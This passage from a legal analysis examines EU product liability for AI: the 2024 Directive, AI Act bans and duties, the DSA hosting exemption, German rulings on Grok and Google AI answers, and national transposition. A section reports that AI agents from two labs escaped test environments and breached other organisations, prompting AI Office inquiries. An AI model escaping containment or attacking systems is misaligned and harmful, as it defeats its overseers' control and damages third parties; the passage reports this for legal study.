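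A company that lawfully sells the first copy of a high-risk system before the cut-off date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hosted system that changes every few months will probably lose this exemption quickly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

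Most general chatbots will not be high-risk even after these dates, because their makers do not intend them for a listed use. The pharmacy chain's chatbot might be high-risk if its purpose makes it a medical device that needs an outside assessment. The amending regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. Under its recitals, a component intended solely for convenience or user assistance has no safety function. But the new definition still covers a component whose failure endangers health, safety or property, so the maker of a voice assistant that controls a gas boiler could not rely on the recital alone to avoid it.

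Claimants can rely on other safety laws that already apply, without waiting for the AI Act. For example, the EU's medical device rules remain in force, and breaching one of them can trigger the presumption of defect if that rule was meant to prevent the kind of injury the patient suffered.

### Bans and the duty to disclose AI

Some of the AI Act's rules on AI systems already apply and concern harm to individuals. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025, including those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities. If a company designed a companion chatbot to make a depressed teenager afraid to leave the conversation, and the teenager became seriously ill, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities could be a better basis for the presumption of defect than Article 55. The company might argue that a ban on a practice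 is not a requirement for a product, but that argument is weak when the practice is selling a product with dangerous behaviour.

The ninth ban, which took effect in December 2026, covers AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The recitals list training a model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse as examples of safeguards, and a provider must account for reasonably foreseeable attempts to get round these safeguards.

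This second part of the ban closely resembles a safety requirement. Suppose an image generator without such safeguards produces fake nude pictures of a student, and she develops clinical depression. The 2024 Directive covers the depression but not the violation of her privacy in itself. The legislators mentioned lasting psychological harm when they explained the ban, so she has a strong argument that the ban was meant to protect against her injury. She would still have to prove that the pictures caused her illness, and the company might object that the pictures are information.

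Since August 2026 chatbots have also had to tell users that they are dealing with AI. The European Commission describes the transparency rules as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. A breach of this duty might help a man who fell ill after a chatbot persuaded him that a real woman was waiting to meet him, but it would not help the cough syrup parent, who knew that the pharmacy's assistant was a chatbot.

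### Why compliance is not a defence

The 2024 Directive does not presume that a product meeting safety requirements is free of defect. Under Article 7(2)(f), relevant safety requirements are one of the circumstances a court considers, and a product can meet all of them and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act address few of the ordinary accidents that general-purpose models can cause. A company may have thoroughly tested whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, documented everything and answered every question from the AI Office, but none of this helps a court decide whether the model should have given the right dose of a medicine for a four-year-old. The AI Office also does not approve models before their release, so a company cannot treat the lack of an objection as proof that its model is safe.

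Compliance can still be useful evidence. If the laboratory's documentation shows that it tested the model carefully on medicine doses and found almost no errors, this supports the argument that the design was sound. But if the documentation records that the model failed one dose question in fifty, and the laboratory released the model without a warning, the claimant may need little other evidence.

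### How an AI Office intervention counts

Under Article 7(2)(g), a court must consider recalls and other relevant safety interventions by the company or a "competent authority". The AI Office should count as a competent authority, since it is the only body that can enforce the rules on models and it can seek a model's withdrawal. Its interventions differ greatly in their weight as evidence, and none creates a presumption of defect.

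A decision to withdraw a model because it helps users make poison would be powerful evidence in a poisoning case. An order to add safeguards would also carry weight if the safeguards concerned the danger that injured the claimant. Opening formal proceedings shows only that the AI Office has a suspicion, and a request for information shows even less. A fine for lacking a copyright policy is unrelated to product safety.

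Because the AI Office prefers dialogue, many problems may never reach a formal decision. If a laboratory quietly disables a feature after such a dialogue, a claimant who finds out can treat this as an intervention by the company, which Article 7(2)(g) also covers.

The claimant can also use a final decision that the laboratory breached Article 55 to establish the breach under Article 10(2)(b). A national judge would be very reluctant to find that the laboratory had complied, because a Commission decision is a binding EU act that only the EU's own courts can annul. EU competition law expressly forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision, but the AI Act of 2024 contained no such rule for general-purpose models. The judge would still have to decide whether Article 55 was meant to protect against the claimant's injury, a question the AI Office has no reason to answer.

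### Obtaining documents filed with the AI Office

The AI Office may know far more about a model than any claimant does, but claimants will seldom get its file by asking for it. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges the Office to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The European Commission also promises to keep reports made through its complaint and whistleblower tools confidential. Anyone living in the EU can request Commission documents under the EU's public access rules, but those rules have exceptions for commercial interests and investigations. In competition cases, the Court of Justice has accepted a general presumption that the Commission's investigation files are confidential.

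A claimant is better off requesting evidence from the company than from regulators. Article 9 of the 2024 Directive covers relevant evidence at the defendant's disposal, and the company keeps its own copies of what it sends to regulators. The duty of confidentiality in Article 78 of the AI Act binds regulators, so the company cannot use it to withhold its own test results, though it can still ask the court to protect its trade secrets.

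The AI Act makes a request for disclosure easier to write. A claimant with no inside knowledge of an AI company can ask for the technical documentation required by Article 53, the evaluations and incident reports required by Article 55, and the company's relevant answers to the AI Office. The company would struggle to object that the request is vague, because the law specifies the documents. It may still object that a document is irrelevant, and should succeed if, for example, the claim concerns a dose of cough syrup and the document is a report on biological weapons.

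Article 53 also helps the parent if they sue only the pharmacy chain. In that case, Article 9 gives the parent no access to files that only the laboratory holds, but Article 53 requires the laboratory to give the chain information about the model's limitations, and the parent can request that information from the chain. If it includes a warning about children's doses that the chain ignored, the parent has strong evidence against the chain. If it includes no warning about children's doses, the parent has a reason to sue the laboratory as well.

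### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first real test of Article 55 concerns AI agents that attacked other organisations. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later, on 31 July, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026).

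Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed in October that the AI Office was looking into both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, did not name the companies but said the first requests concerned security, external evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

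By 6 December 2026 the AI Office had not opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that the Commission is preparing them and could start in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. That timing would match the Commission's pace under the Digital Services Act, where it opened a case against X within months of the rules taking effect (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

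The companies' main defence is likely to be the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think the exemption puts these tests outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption expressly covers testing, but Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. Both incidents happened before the AI Office gained its powers on 2 August, which may give the companies another objection to a fine.

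A finding against either company would do little for the organisations their agents attacked, because only natural persons can claim under the 2024 Directive. Individuals whose data the agents destroyed could not claim under the directive either, because the incidents happened months before it began to apply. They would have to rely on negligence or other national laws, where a finding of poor risk assessment could be useful evidence.

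The benefit to later claimants would depend on what the AI Office found. Suppose it decides in 2027 that a company's test environment was too easy to escape. If an agent on the market erases a woman's photos in 2028, she could cite the decision, but the company would reply that the test environment was never part of the product she used. Suppose instead that the AI Office finds that the company never properly assessed the model's tendency to break into other computers, and the company then sells an agent built on that model. That decision would concern the danger that harmed her, so she could use it to make her claim plausible enough for disclosure and to argue for the presumption of defect.

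The AI Office could also end a case without any finding, by making a company's promises to reduce a risk legally binding. Claimants could then cite this as an official intervention under Article 7(2)(g), but they would have to prove the breach of Article 55 themselves. Waiting for the AI Office to finish is risky, because the 2024 Directive keeps the three-year limit for suing, and a company could use news coverage of the investigation to argue that the three years had already begun.

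## The Digital Services Act and court rulings on AI answers, 2022 to 2026

A company sued over a chatbot's answer may argue that it only stores or displays what other people wrote. EU law has given such intermediaries limited protection from liability since 2000. The *Digital Services Act* (2022), which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps that protection and adds duties for the largest online services. If that protection covered AI answers, a company could defeat a claim even if the court accepted that a dangerous answer can show that software is defective.

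### The hosting exemption

Hosting means storing information that a user supplies, at the user's request. Social networks, video sites and online marketplaces do this. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a host is not liable for stored content if it does not know the content is illegal. In a damages claim, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it finds out, it keeps the exemption only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access to it.

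Suppose a man writes on a parenting forum that a named pharmacist sells stolen medicine. If the claim is false, the man is liable as soon as he posts it, but the forum is at risk only if it learns of the lie and leaves it online. The forum did not choose the words and could hardly check every post before it appears. Article 8 of the Act bars member states from requiring hosts to monitor everything they store. German courts treat search engines similarly. But a company that makes its own statement is in principle liable as if it were the author, as the law firm SKW Schwarz explains.

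The exemption therefore depends on who supplied the information. Under Recital 18, the exemption does not cover information that comes from the service provider itself. It also does not protect a provider whose active role gives it knowledge of, or control over, a user's content.

### A chatbot, a search summary and a social media post

When a parent asks the pharmacy chain's chatbot about cough syrup, the company's software composes the answer. The chain is not a host of the tenfold dose, because the parent did not supply that figure. The chain may store the conversation so that the parent can reread it, but the answer is still the chain's own. The company has a better argument if the user supplied the mistake, for example by uploading a leaflet with a misprinted dose and asking for a translation. Even then, the company's software composed the translated text.

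AI summaries in search results are harder to classify because they draw on other people's websites. The Digital Services Act counts search engines as intermediary services but does not specify which of its exemptions, if any, covers them. A summary that repeats one sentence from a web page and links to it resembles an ordinary search result. But if the software merges pages about two different people into a single accusation, no website owner supplied that accusation.

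The exemption works best for a social network. If a parent copies the chatbot's answer into a post, the network stores it at the parent's request, and it doesn't matter that software wrote the text. The exemption protects the network but not the company behind the chatbot. Even a complaint may not end that protection, because the network loses the exemption only for illegal content, and a mistaken dose can be dangerous without being illegal. The protection is less secure if the network's own AI assistant drafted the post, because the network's software then produced the words, even though a user chose to publish them.

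### German rulings on AI statements

Users of the social network X can put questions to the chatbot Grok, which replies publicly from its own account. In August 2025, one reply listed German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state money, including the campaigning association Campact, which denied receiving any. On 23 September, LG Hamburg (2025), a regional court (*Landgericht*), issued an interim injunction against the operator of the account, which heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies as xAI, Grok's developer. The company offered no evidence that the claim was true. The court held that the company had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them on its account. It also rejected the idea that users do not take an AI's statements as fact, because Grok described its own statements as fact-based. The order does not discuss the hosting exemption.

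LG München I (2026) dealt with the exemption directly in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026 someone searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It then listed the typical features of the alleged scam and advised readers on what to do. The software had confused the publisher and a related company with unrelated businesses. One of the sources it cited, a law firm's warning, mentioned neither the publisher nor the related company.

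Google argued that it had only summarised other people's websites. The court disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and it could have compared the overview with the sources. The judges also reasoned that letting Google escape liability would leave a gap in protection, since the victims could not sue the website owners over a statement those owners had never made. They therefore refused Google the hosting exemption.

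Google also argued that users can check the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The judges compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher is responsible even though readers can learn more from the article. They added that a summary would be of little use if everyone had to check all its sources. This reasoning resembles the rule in the 2024 Directive that a general warning cannot make a defective product safe.

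The judgment of 28 May is less decisive on the exemption than it looks. The court noted that Article 6(4) of the Digital Services Act lets judges order even an exempt host to stop an infringement. The publishers could therefore have obtained an injunction even if Google was exempt, provided the law required Google to act. A court deciding on damages would need to examine the exemption more closely. The judgment also left open whether Google had to check the text before anyone complained, because the publishers had complained in February. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

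A court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning on 24 September 2026. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes how Google's AI Mode, which answers questions in full text, attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes to a doctor when they belonged to another former professor. The doctor wrote to Google on the day he found out, and his lawyer later sent a formal warning, but Google refused to act. The judges remarked that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

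LG Berlin II (2026) took almost the opposite view on 1 June, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode named cheap imitations of its scents when users asked for them. The court held that an average user sees these answers as a new format for search results and doesn't expect the search company to create content. In the court's view, the search company did not steer the answers, which depended on what other people had published.

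The two courts answered different legal questions. A company's use of a trade mark is unlawful only if it is part of the company's own commercial communication, and the Berlin court asked whether users would connect the search company with the perfumes. It did not have to decide who was responsible for an invented fact. Still, its finding that the company had no decisive influence over the answers is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's finding that only Google had such influence.

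Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two judgments, leans towards the Berlin view. It argues that this view better reflects how AI search works, and that the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content does not treat an AI provider as the author of every output. The first argument works for a faithful summary but not for the Munich overview, whose accusations appeared on none of the linked pages. The second is weak because Article 2(5) of the AI Act leaves the Digital Services Act's liability exemptions unchanged. For the same reason, a claimant cannot defeat the exemption merely by showing that Google is a "provider" under the AI Act, a point the Munich court mentioned in passing.

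In another German case, the chatbot on a Recklinghausen cosmetic clinic's website falsely told a visitor in April 2025 that the clinic's two managing doctors were specialists in plastic surgery. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from correct texts. The clinic lost, partly because it had easily stopped the false answers afterwards with a new instruction and a keyword filter, which showed that it had enough control. The pharmacy chain would face the same difficulty if it claimed to have no influence over what its chatbot tells parents.

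A Frankfurt court had considered AI Overviews even earlier, when a group of plastic surgeons complained about a summary of penis enlargement procedures. It dismissed their application because the text was not false when read as a whole, according to PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons' AI Overview lawsuit*. But the court thought a false overview could unlawfully obstruct other businesses, since people who read the summary are less likely to visit their websites. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* explains that this reasoning comes from antitrust law.

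| Court and date | Claimant | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | Plastic surgeons | Antitrust law | Application dismissed |
| LG Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | Campact | An association's personality right | Injunction against the operator of Grok's account |
| LG München I, 28 May 2026 | Two publishing companies | A company's personality right | Injunction against Google on most points |
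| LG Berlin II, 1 June 2026 | Perfume company | Trade mark and unfair competition law | Application dismissed |
| Aachen, 24 September 2026 | Doctor | Personality right | Injunction against Google |

### What the rulings mean for product liability

None of these cases concerned product liability. The personality right protects the reputation of a person or organisation, and the 2024 Directive does not cover damage to reputation alone. The claimants also wanted the company to stop making a statement, whereas a parent whose child was poisoned wants compensation. German law allows courts to order a company to stop even if the company was not at fault.

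The rulings make it harder for an AI company to claim that it only passes on other people's words. In *Krone*, the newspaper published someone else's horseradish advice, whereas the Munich court found that Google's software had created the false claims. This supports the European Law Institute's distinction between an AI system that displays somebody else's recipe and one that composes its own.

But a company's own statement can still be information. The *Kronen-Zeitung* chose to print the horseradish column, and it would not have become liable under the 1985 Directive just because a staff member had written the column. A defendant could cite the Munich court's comparison with a newspaper headline to argue for treating an AI answer like printed text. A claimant should therefore rely on the court's findings that the software invented a connection and that only its operator could correct it,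 rather than on the conclusion that the operator made a statement.

The Munich judgment also weakens one argument for excluding AI answers from product liability, Advocate General Hogan's concern for press freedom in *Krone*. LG München I gave Google's freedom of expression limited weight because an algorithm had generated the opinion and it expressed nobody's conviction. The court saw the overview mainly as a commercial activity. If other courts agree, AI companies will find it hard to claim the protection that Hogan wanted for newspapers.

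### App stores and model repositories

The Digital Services Act also helps determine when a platform is liable for an AI product that someone else sells on it. Suppose a hiker buys a mushroom app in an app store. The app's developer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there. The app identifies a death cap as edible, and a court accepts that this shows a defect.

Article 8(4) of the 2024 Directive can make the app store liable in the same way as a distributor. This applies only if the store is an online platform on which consumers can make contracts with traders, and is not already liable in another role, such as manufacturer or importer. Under Article 6(3) of the Digital Services Act, the store must also present the app, or enable the purchase, in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that the store itself provides the app or has authority or control over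 the developer. Even then, the store can avoid liability, as any distributor can, by naming a responsible company in the EU in time.

An average consumer would probably not think the store made the mushroom app if the page clearly shows the developer's name. That may change if the store puts its own logo on the page, bills the customer in its own name and recommends the app as part of "our health collection". A court could draw on the Court of Justice's 2022 *Louboutin* judgment, which concerned trade marks on an online marketplace. As LG Berlin II summarises it, users may connect a marketplace with other sellers' goods if it presents their offers and its own in a uniform way, displays its logo on all of them, and stores and ships the goods. An app store that reviews, delivers and updates every app does something similar for software. But *Louboutin* was about the use of a brand, and a store's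 technical checks do not by themselves suggest that it controls the developer.

If the store resells subscriptions to the app, it is an ordinary distributor and can be liable even if its presentation of the app is not misleading. Otherwise, the hosting exemption may protect the store as an intermediary. Article 30 of the Digital Services Act requires the store to collect traders' names and addresses before they sell to consumers. These records help the hiker identify the developer, though a foreign address does not give him anyone to sue in the EU.

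A model repository, a website where developers publish models for others to download, is even less likely to be liable under Article 8(4). Many uploads come from researchers or hobbyists who are not traders, and most users download a model for free without thinking that the repository made it. If a student publishes a mushroom model and a hiker downloads it, the repository resembles a host storing the student's file. But if the repository runs the model on its own computers and offers it to the public under its own name as "our mushroom expert", it is a manufacturer and can be liable even if it misled no one about its role.

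### Whether recital 17 excludes hosts

Recital 17 of the 2024 Directive excludes internet access providers from liability for related services, because the manufacturer does not control internet access services. Wagner reads the recital as also excluding hosts, but the wording does not support this because it mentions only internet access services.

That reason applies to the mobile network a hiker uses to reach a mushroom chatbot, but not to the cloud company the pharmacy chain hires to store the weights of its customers' children. The chain chooses this company and agrees to connect its service to the chatbot. The service meets the definition in Article 4(3) because the chatbot could not calculate doses by weight without it. If the service mixes up two records, the chatbot may calculate a dose for a much heavier child, and the cloud company may be liable for a defective component.

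The hosting exemption might not help the cloud company either. It protects a host from liability for what users ask it to store, but here the chain supplied the correct weights and the storage service mixed them up. Wagner's conclusion is more convincing for an ordinary social network, which stores posts but isn't needed for another product to work. A court should therefore ask what the hosting service does for the particular product, rather than exclude every company that stores data.

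### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The Digital Services Act imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission had to decide whether a chatbot fits either category. In October 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission said it was assessing the figure, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*. The Commission also indicated that large AI models could fall under the Act if a company built them into an already designated service.

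The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). By then OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) puts the deadline for complying with the additional duties at the end of December 2026. The 2024 Directive therefore begins to apply about three weeks before that deadline.

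The Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine is broad enough to include a chatbot that searches the web. Article 3(j) defines it as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites on any subject and returns results "in any format". Recital 119 of the AI Act gives the example of a chatbot that searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and generates a single answer from several sources.

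However, ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the duties apply to its search function, whose 159.1 million users are only part of ChatGPT's audience. A parent's question about cough syrup is clearly covered if ChatGPT searches the web to answer it, but a teenager's months of confiding in it may not be if they never trigger a search. The distinction is awkward because the same model writes both kinds of answer and a person may not notice when it searches.

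The hosting exemption depends on who supplied the particular information, so the designation alone does not qualify ChatGPT for it. OpenAI could argue that it does, because the Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service and reserves its exemptions for such services. But an online marketplace is also an intermediary service, and it is responsible for its own advertisements even though it hosts its sellers' listings. ChatGPT could likewise be an intermediary when it links to a medical website but the source of the information when it makes up a dose.

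### Duties to assess systemic risks

Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, a designated company must assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year, and before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. They include illegal content, harm to fundamental rights and elections, and serious harm to public health, children, or people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds, such as changing the service's design or testing its algorithms. The company must also pay for independent audits, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

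Unlike the AI Act's concept of systemic risk, the Digital Services Act's does not depend on how advanced the model is. If ChatGPT gives wrong dosage information to enough people to threaten public health, OpenAI has to assess that risk, at least for ChatGPT's search function.

Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to avoid duplicating these duties. Under the recital, a model built into a designated platform or search engine is subject to the risk management rules of the Digital Services Act, and the corresponding duties in the AI Act should be presumed fulfilled. OpenAI might cite this recital against a claimant who relies on a breach of Article 55. But the presumption does not apply to significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. If a laboratory also sells the model as an agent that breaks into online accounts, a risk assessment for the search engine does not replace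 testing the agent. The recital is also not binding, and no article repeats it.

The connection in Recital 120 is narrower: the AI Act's duties to mark AI-generated content help large platforms that must limit disinformation. Labelling a fake video may protect an election, but the parent would not have learned from such a label that the dose was wrong.

### A breach as evidence of defect

A breach of Article 34 or 35 of the Digital Services Act would probably not create a presumption of defect by itself. Article 10(2)(b) of the 2024 Directive requires a breach of a mandatory product safety requirement, whereas the Act regulates services. Article 2(4) of the Act also preserves EU law on consumer protection and product safety, which suggests that the legislators did not regard the Act as product safety law.

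A claimant could answer that this distinction makes little sense for software, because the 2024 Directive treats a program as a product even when people use it as a service. Article 35 may also require a company to change the program's design to protect users' health. That argument is reasonable if the company identified a specific danger and did nothing about it, but not if its audit report was merely late. Suppose OpenAI recorded that its search answers often overstated children's doses, decided that a check against a medical database was necessary, and then left it out. The missing check would relate directly to a child's poisoning. But Article 35 usually leaves the choice of measures to the company, so in most cases a claimant could not point to a specific safety requirement that the product failed to meet.

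Even without a presumption, the risk assessment may help a claimant prove that the company foresaw the use that injured them and knew of a safer design. Both matter when a court assesses the product under Article 7. The company must publish a report on its assessment and the measures it took, although it may remove confidential information. Because the duty to publish follows the first audit, ChatGPT's report may not appear until early 2028. A claimant who sues earlier can ask the court to order disclosure of the assessment itself.

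The Commission's findings carry more weight under the Digital Services Act than under the AI Act. Article 82(3) forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same matter. If the Commission decided that OpenAI had failed to reduce the risk of dangerous medical answers, a German judge could not find that the company had complied. The judge would still have to decide whether ChatGPT was defective and whether the defect caused the injury.

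Article 54 also gives users of an online service a right to seek compensation for harm caused when the service breaches the Act. This right is not limited to the types of damage listed in the 2024 Directive, so it could in principle cover lost money. But it operates under EU and national law, which leaves open how a claimant must prove fault and causation. Because the right belongs to users, a parent who asked ChatGPT about a dose could rely on it more easily than the child who drank the medicine.

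## National laws and the start date of 9 December 2026

The parent in the cough syrup case would normally sue under a national law, not the 2024 Directive. Article 22 gives the 27 member states until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished transposing it. Germany has since passed its law, and Austria has published a draft. The table adds both changes to the survey results.

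| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law passed | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Ministry draft, no government bill | Austria |
| First steps only | Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public step | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

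Such surveys go out of date quickly. On 24 June, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed Lithuania among the countries without significant progress, and the Lithuanian parliament passed its law the next day. Slovakia and the Netherlands were on course to adopt their bills in the autumn, so more countries may be ready by 9 December. Northern Ireland must also transpose the directive, although the United Kingdom has left the EU.

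### Germany

The German parliament's notice *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the final vote on the country's new product liability law for 8 October 2026. The Bundestag passed the law that day, and it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). It replaces an act of 1989. The federal government had explained its plans in detail in February, in the notes to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026). A parliamentary committee made a recommendation before the vote, so the final act may differ from the bill in places.

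The notes repeat the examples in recital 13 and do not mention chatbots, so they do not settle whether a chatbot's answer is information. The question had reached the Bundestag, because an expert statement submitted by Schmidt-Kessel cites a 2025 article by Schenk whose title asks whether the directive covers false AI answers. The bill's definition of a product includes software and has no exception for information. A German claimant can therefore make the same textual argument as under Article 4(1) of the directive, and a defendant can reply by citing the notes instead of the recital.

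The government did take a position on other disputed points, including the development risk defence. If a maker still controls a product after launch, the bill ties the defence to the state of knowledge when that control ends, or when the harm occurs if the maker is still in control then. According to the notes, the maker must therefore keep following scientific progress and correct defects that become discoverable.

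The German government also considers that companies of any size may agree that one will not seek recourse from the other. In its view, the directive's rule on small software makers merely confirms this freedom. A large AI laboratory could therefore ask a German pharmacy chain to waive recourse against it.

Under German law, the owner of deleted family photos can claim the cost of restoring them, even without having the work done. If nobody can restore them, the owner receives compensation only if the data had economic value. A family may therefore receive nothing for the sentimental loss if an AI agent deletes its only wedding pictures. Users can claim compensation for pain and suffering if their body or health is injured, which includes a diagnosed psychosis. Close relatives can also claim a payment for their grief if the victim dies.

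According to the notes, a court should have a coherent account of the claim and concrete signs that make it somewhat probable before it orders disclosure. Even when a judge restricts access to trade secrets, the lawyers and at least one other person from each side must be able to see them. For example, a German court could not let the parent's lawyer read the chatbot's hidden instructions but exclude the parent.

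The German government estimated that claimants would request disclosure in about 1,000 cases a year, and that each request would take a court 30 minutes and a company 40 minutes. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, called the figure for courts obviously too low. The figure for companies also looks too low for an AI laboratory that has to search thousands of complaints and explain its test results to a judge. The Bundesrat also wanted claimants to describe the evidence as precisely as they reasonably could. A parent who knows that dose tests exist, but not what the laboratory calls them, could still meet that requirement.

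### Finland, Sweden and Denmark

Article 3 of the directive generally bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules than its own. Article 18 makes an exception for the development risk defence, which shields makers from liability for undiscoverable defects. A state may keep an existing exclusion of this defence, or introduce a new one for specific types of product under certain conditions. Finland has long excluded the defence and plans to keep doing so. Germany excludes it only for genetic engineering, and Hungary limits it for medicines.

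The difference will seldom decide a claim over a hallucination, because the defence is unlikely to succeed in such a case. It matters more if a model develops a kind of dangerous behaviour that no researcher has yet described, because its maker might then avoid liability in Germany but would have to pay in Finland.

Finland and Sweden have also proposed a change that could affect many more AI claims. Under Article 10(4), a claimant who faces "excessive difficulties" of proof has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely. Both countries' drafts leave out the word "excessive". A claim over a wrong dose of cough syrup may be too easy to explain to meet the directive's test, but a Finnish parent could argue that comparing thousands of test results is difficult enough to meet the national one. The company would answer that the directive does not allow a lower threshold, which is a strong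 objection because Article 10, unlike Article 18, gives member states no express choice. A court could resolve the conflict by interpreting the national law as if it included "excessive".

Procedure may also differ for Swedish claimants. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, the official inquiry that drafted the Swedish law left out the directive's disclosure rules because other Swedish laws already cover the subject. Those laws must still give claimants what Article 9 provides for, including the possibility of an order to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the directive goes further than existing Belgian rules on producing documents.

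Denmark proposes to keep an older rule for distributors. Once the victim has proved the damage, the defect and the causal link, the distributor must prove that it was not careless. A Danish shop that resells chatbot subscriptions could therefore face a claim even after naming its supplier, although doing so would normally protect it under the directive. Denmark relies on Article 2(4)(b), which preserves claims on grounds other than a product's defectiveness. It is uncertain whether this provision covers the Danish rule, because the rule still requires a defect.

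Faegre Drinker warns that such differences may encourage claimants to sue in the country whose courts favour them most. The EU's Rome II Regulation reduces the benefit of doing so, because it generally applies the law of the country where the victim lives if the company marketed the product there. A German parent who sues in Finland would therefore usually have to rely on German liability law.

### What a claimant can do in a late country

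Austria's justice ministry sent a draft product liability law to parliament on 23 October 2026, and the consultation ended on 12 November. The draft would replace the 1988 act and apply to products placed on the market after 8 December. Januschewsky reports that the government had not introduced a bill by 4 December.

Suppose a company launches a chatbot in Vienna on 10 December, before the new act exists, and a child is poisoned as a result of its advice. The parent cannot enforce the 2024 Directive against the company, because the company is a private party. The Court of Justice applied this rule in *Faccini Dori* (1994), where a woman at Milan's main station had signed up for an English course. A directive gave consumers the right to cancel such contracts, but Italy had not transposed it in time, so she could not rely on it against the private company that sold the course. A claimant can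 rely on a sufficiently clear and unconditional provision of a directive against the state, so the parent would be in a better position if, for example, a public hospital had made the chatbot.

The parent would have to sue the private company under the 1988 act. Once the deadline has passed, Austrian judges must interpret that act in the light of the new directive as far as possible, but they may not give it a meaning that contradicts its wording. The act defines a product as a movable physical thing, which makes it hard to include a chatbot that runs in a data centre. French judges could more easily include one, since their civil code refers to movable property, which can include intangible things.

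Evidence may be easier to deal with. Judges in many countries already decide for themselves how much weight to give evidence, and can draw conclusions when a company refuses to produce its records. An Austrian judge could use those powers to reach results close to those under the directive's presumptions. But this would help the parent only if the judge first accepted that the chatbot is a product.

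If the claim fails because Austria was late, the parent can seek compensation from the Austrian state. The Court of Justice established this right in *Francovich* (1991). It applies if the directive is meant to give individuals rights, its text shows what those rights are, and the state's breach caused the loss. In *Dillenkofer* (1996), the Court held that taking no steps to transpose a directive in time is by itself a sufficiently serious breach.

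The third condition will be the hardest to meet in a chatbot case. The parent must show that the claim would have succeeded if Austria had transposed the directive, so the court has to decide whether a dangerous answer can prove that software is defective. Austria would in effect be defending the chatbot by arguing that its advice was mere information. The parent would also need to show what evidence the company would have had to disclose, despite never having had the right to demand that evidence.

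Austria could reduce this problem by passing the act in 2027 and applying it to products from 9 December 2026, as in the draft. The Court of Justice has accepted that full retroactive transposition can remedy the harm from a delay, unless the claimant has suffered further losses. The European Commission can take late states to court, but any fine goes to the EU budget.

### The missing day

The directive's original text contained a mistake in its start date. Article 2(1) covered products placed on the market or put into service "after 9 December 2026", which meant from 10 December. Article 21 repeals the 1985 Directive from 9 December and keeps it in force only for products that reached the market before that date, so a chatbot launched on 9 December would have fallen under neither law.

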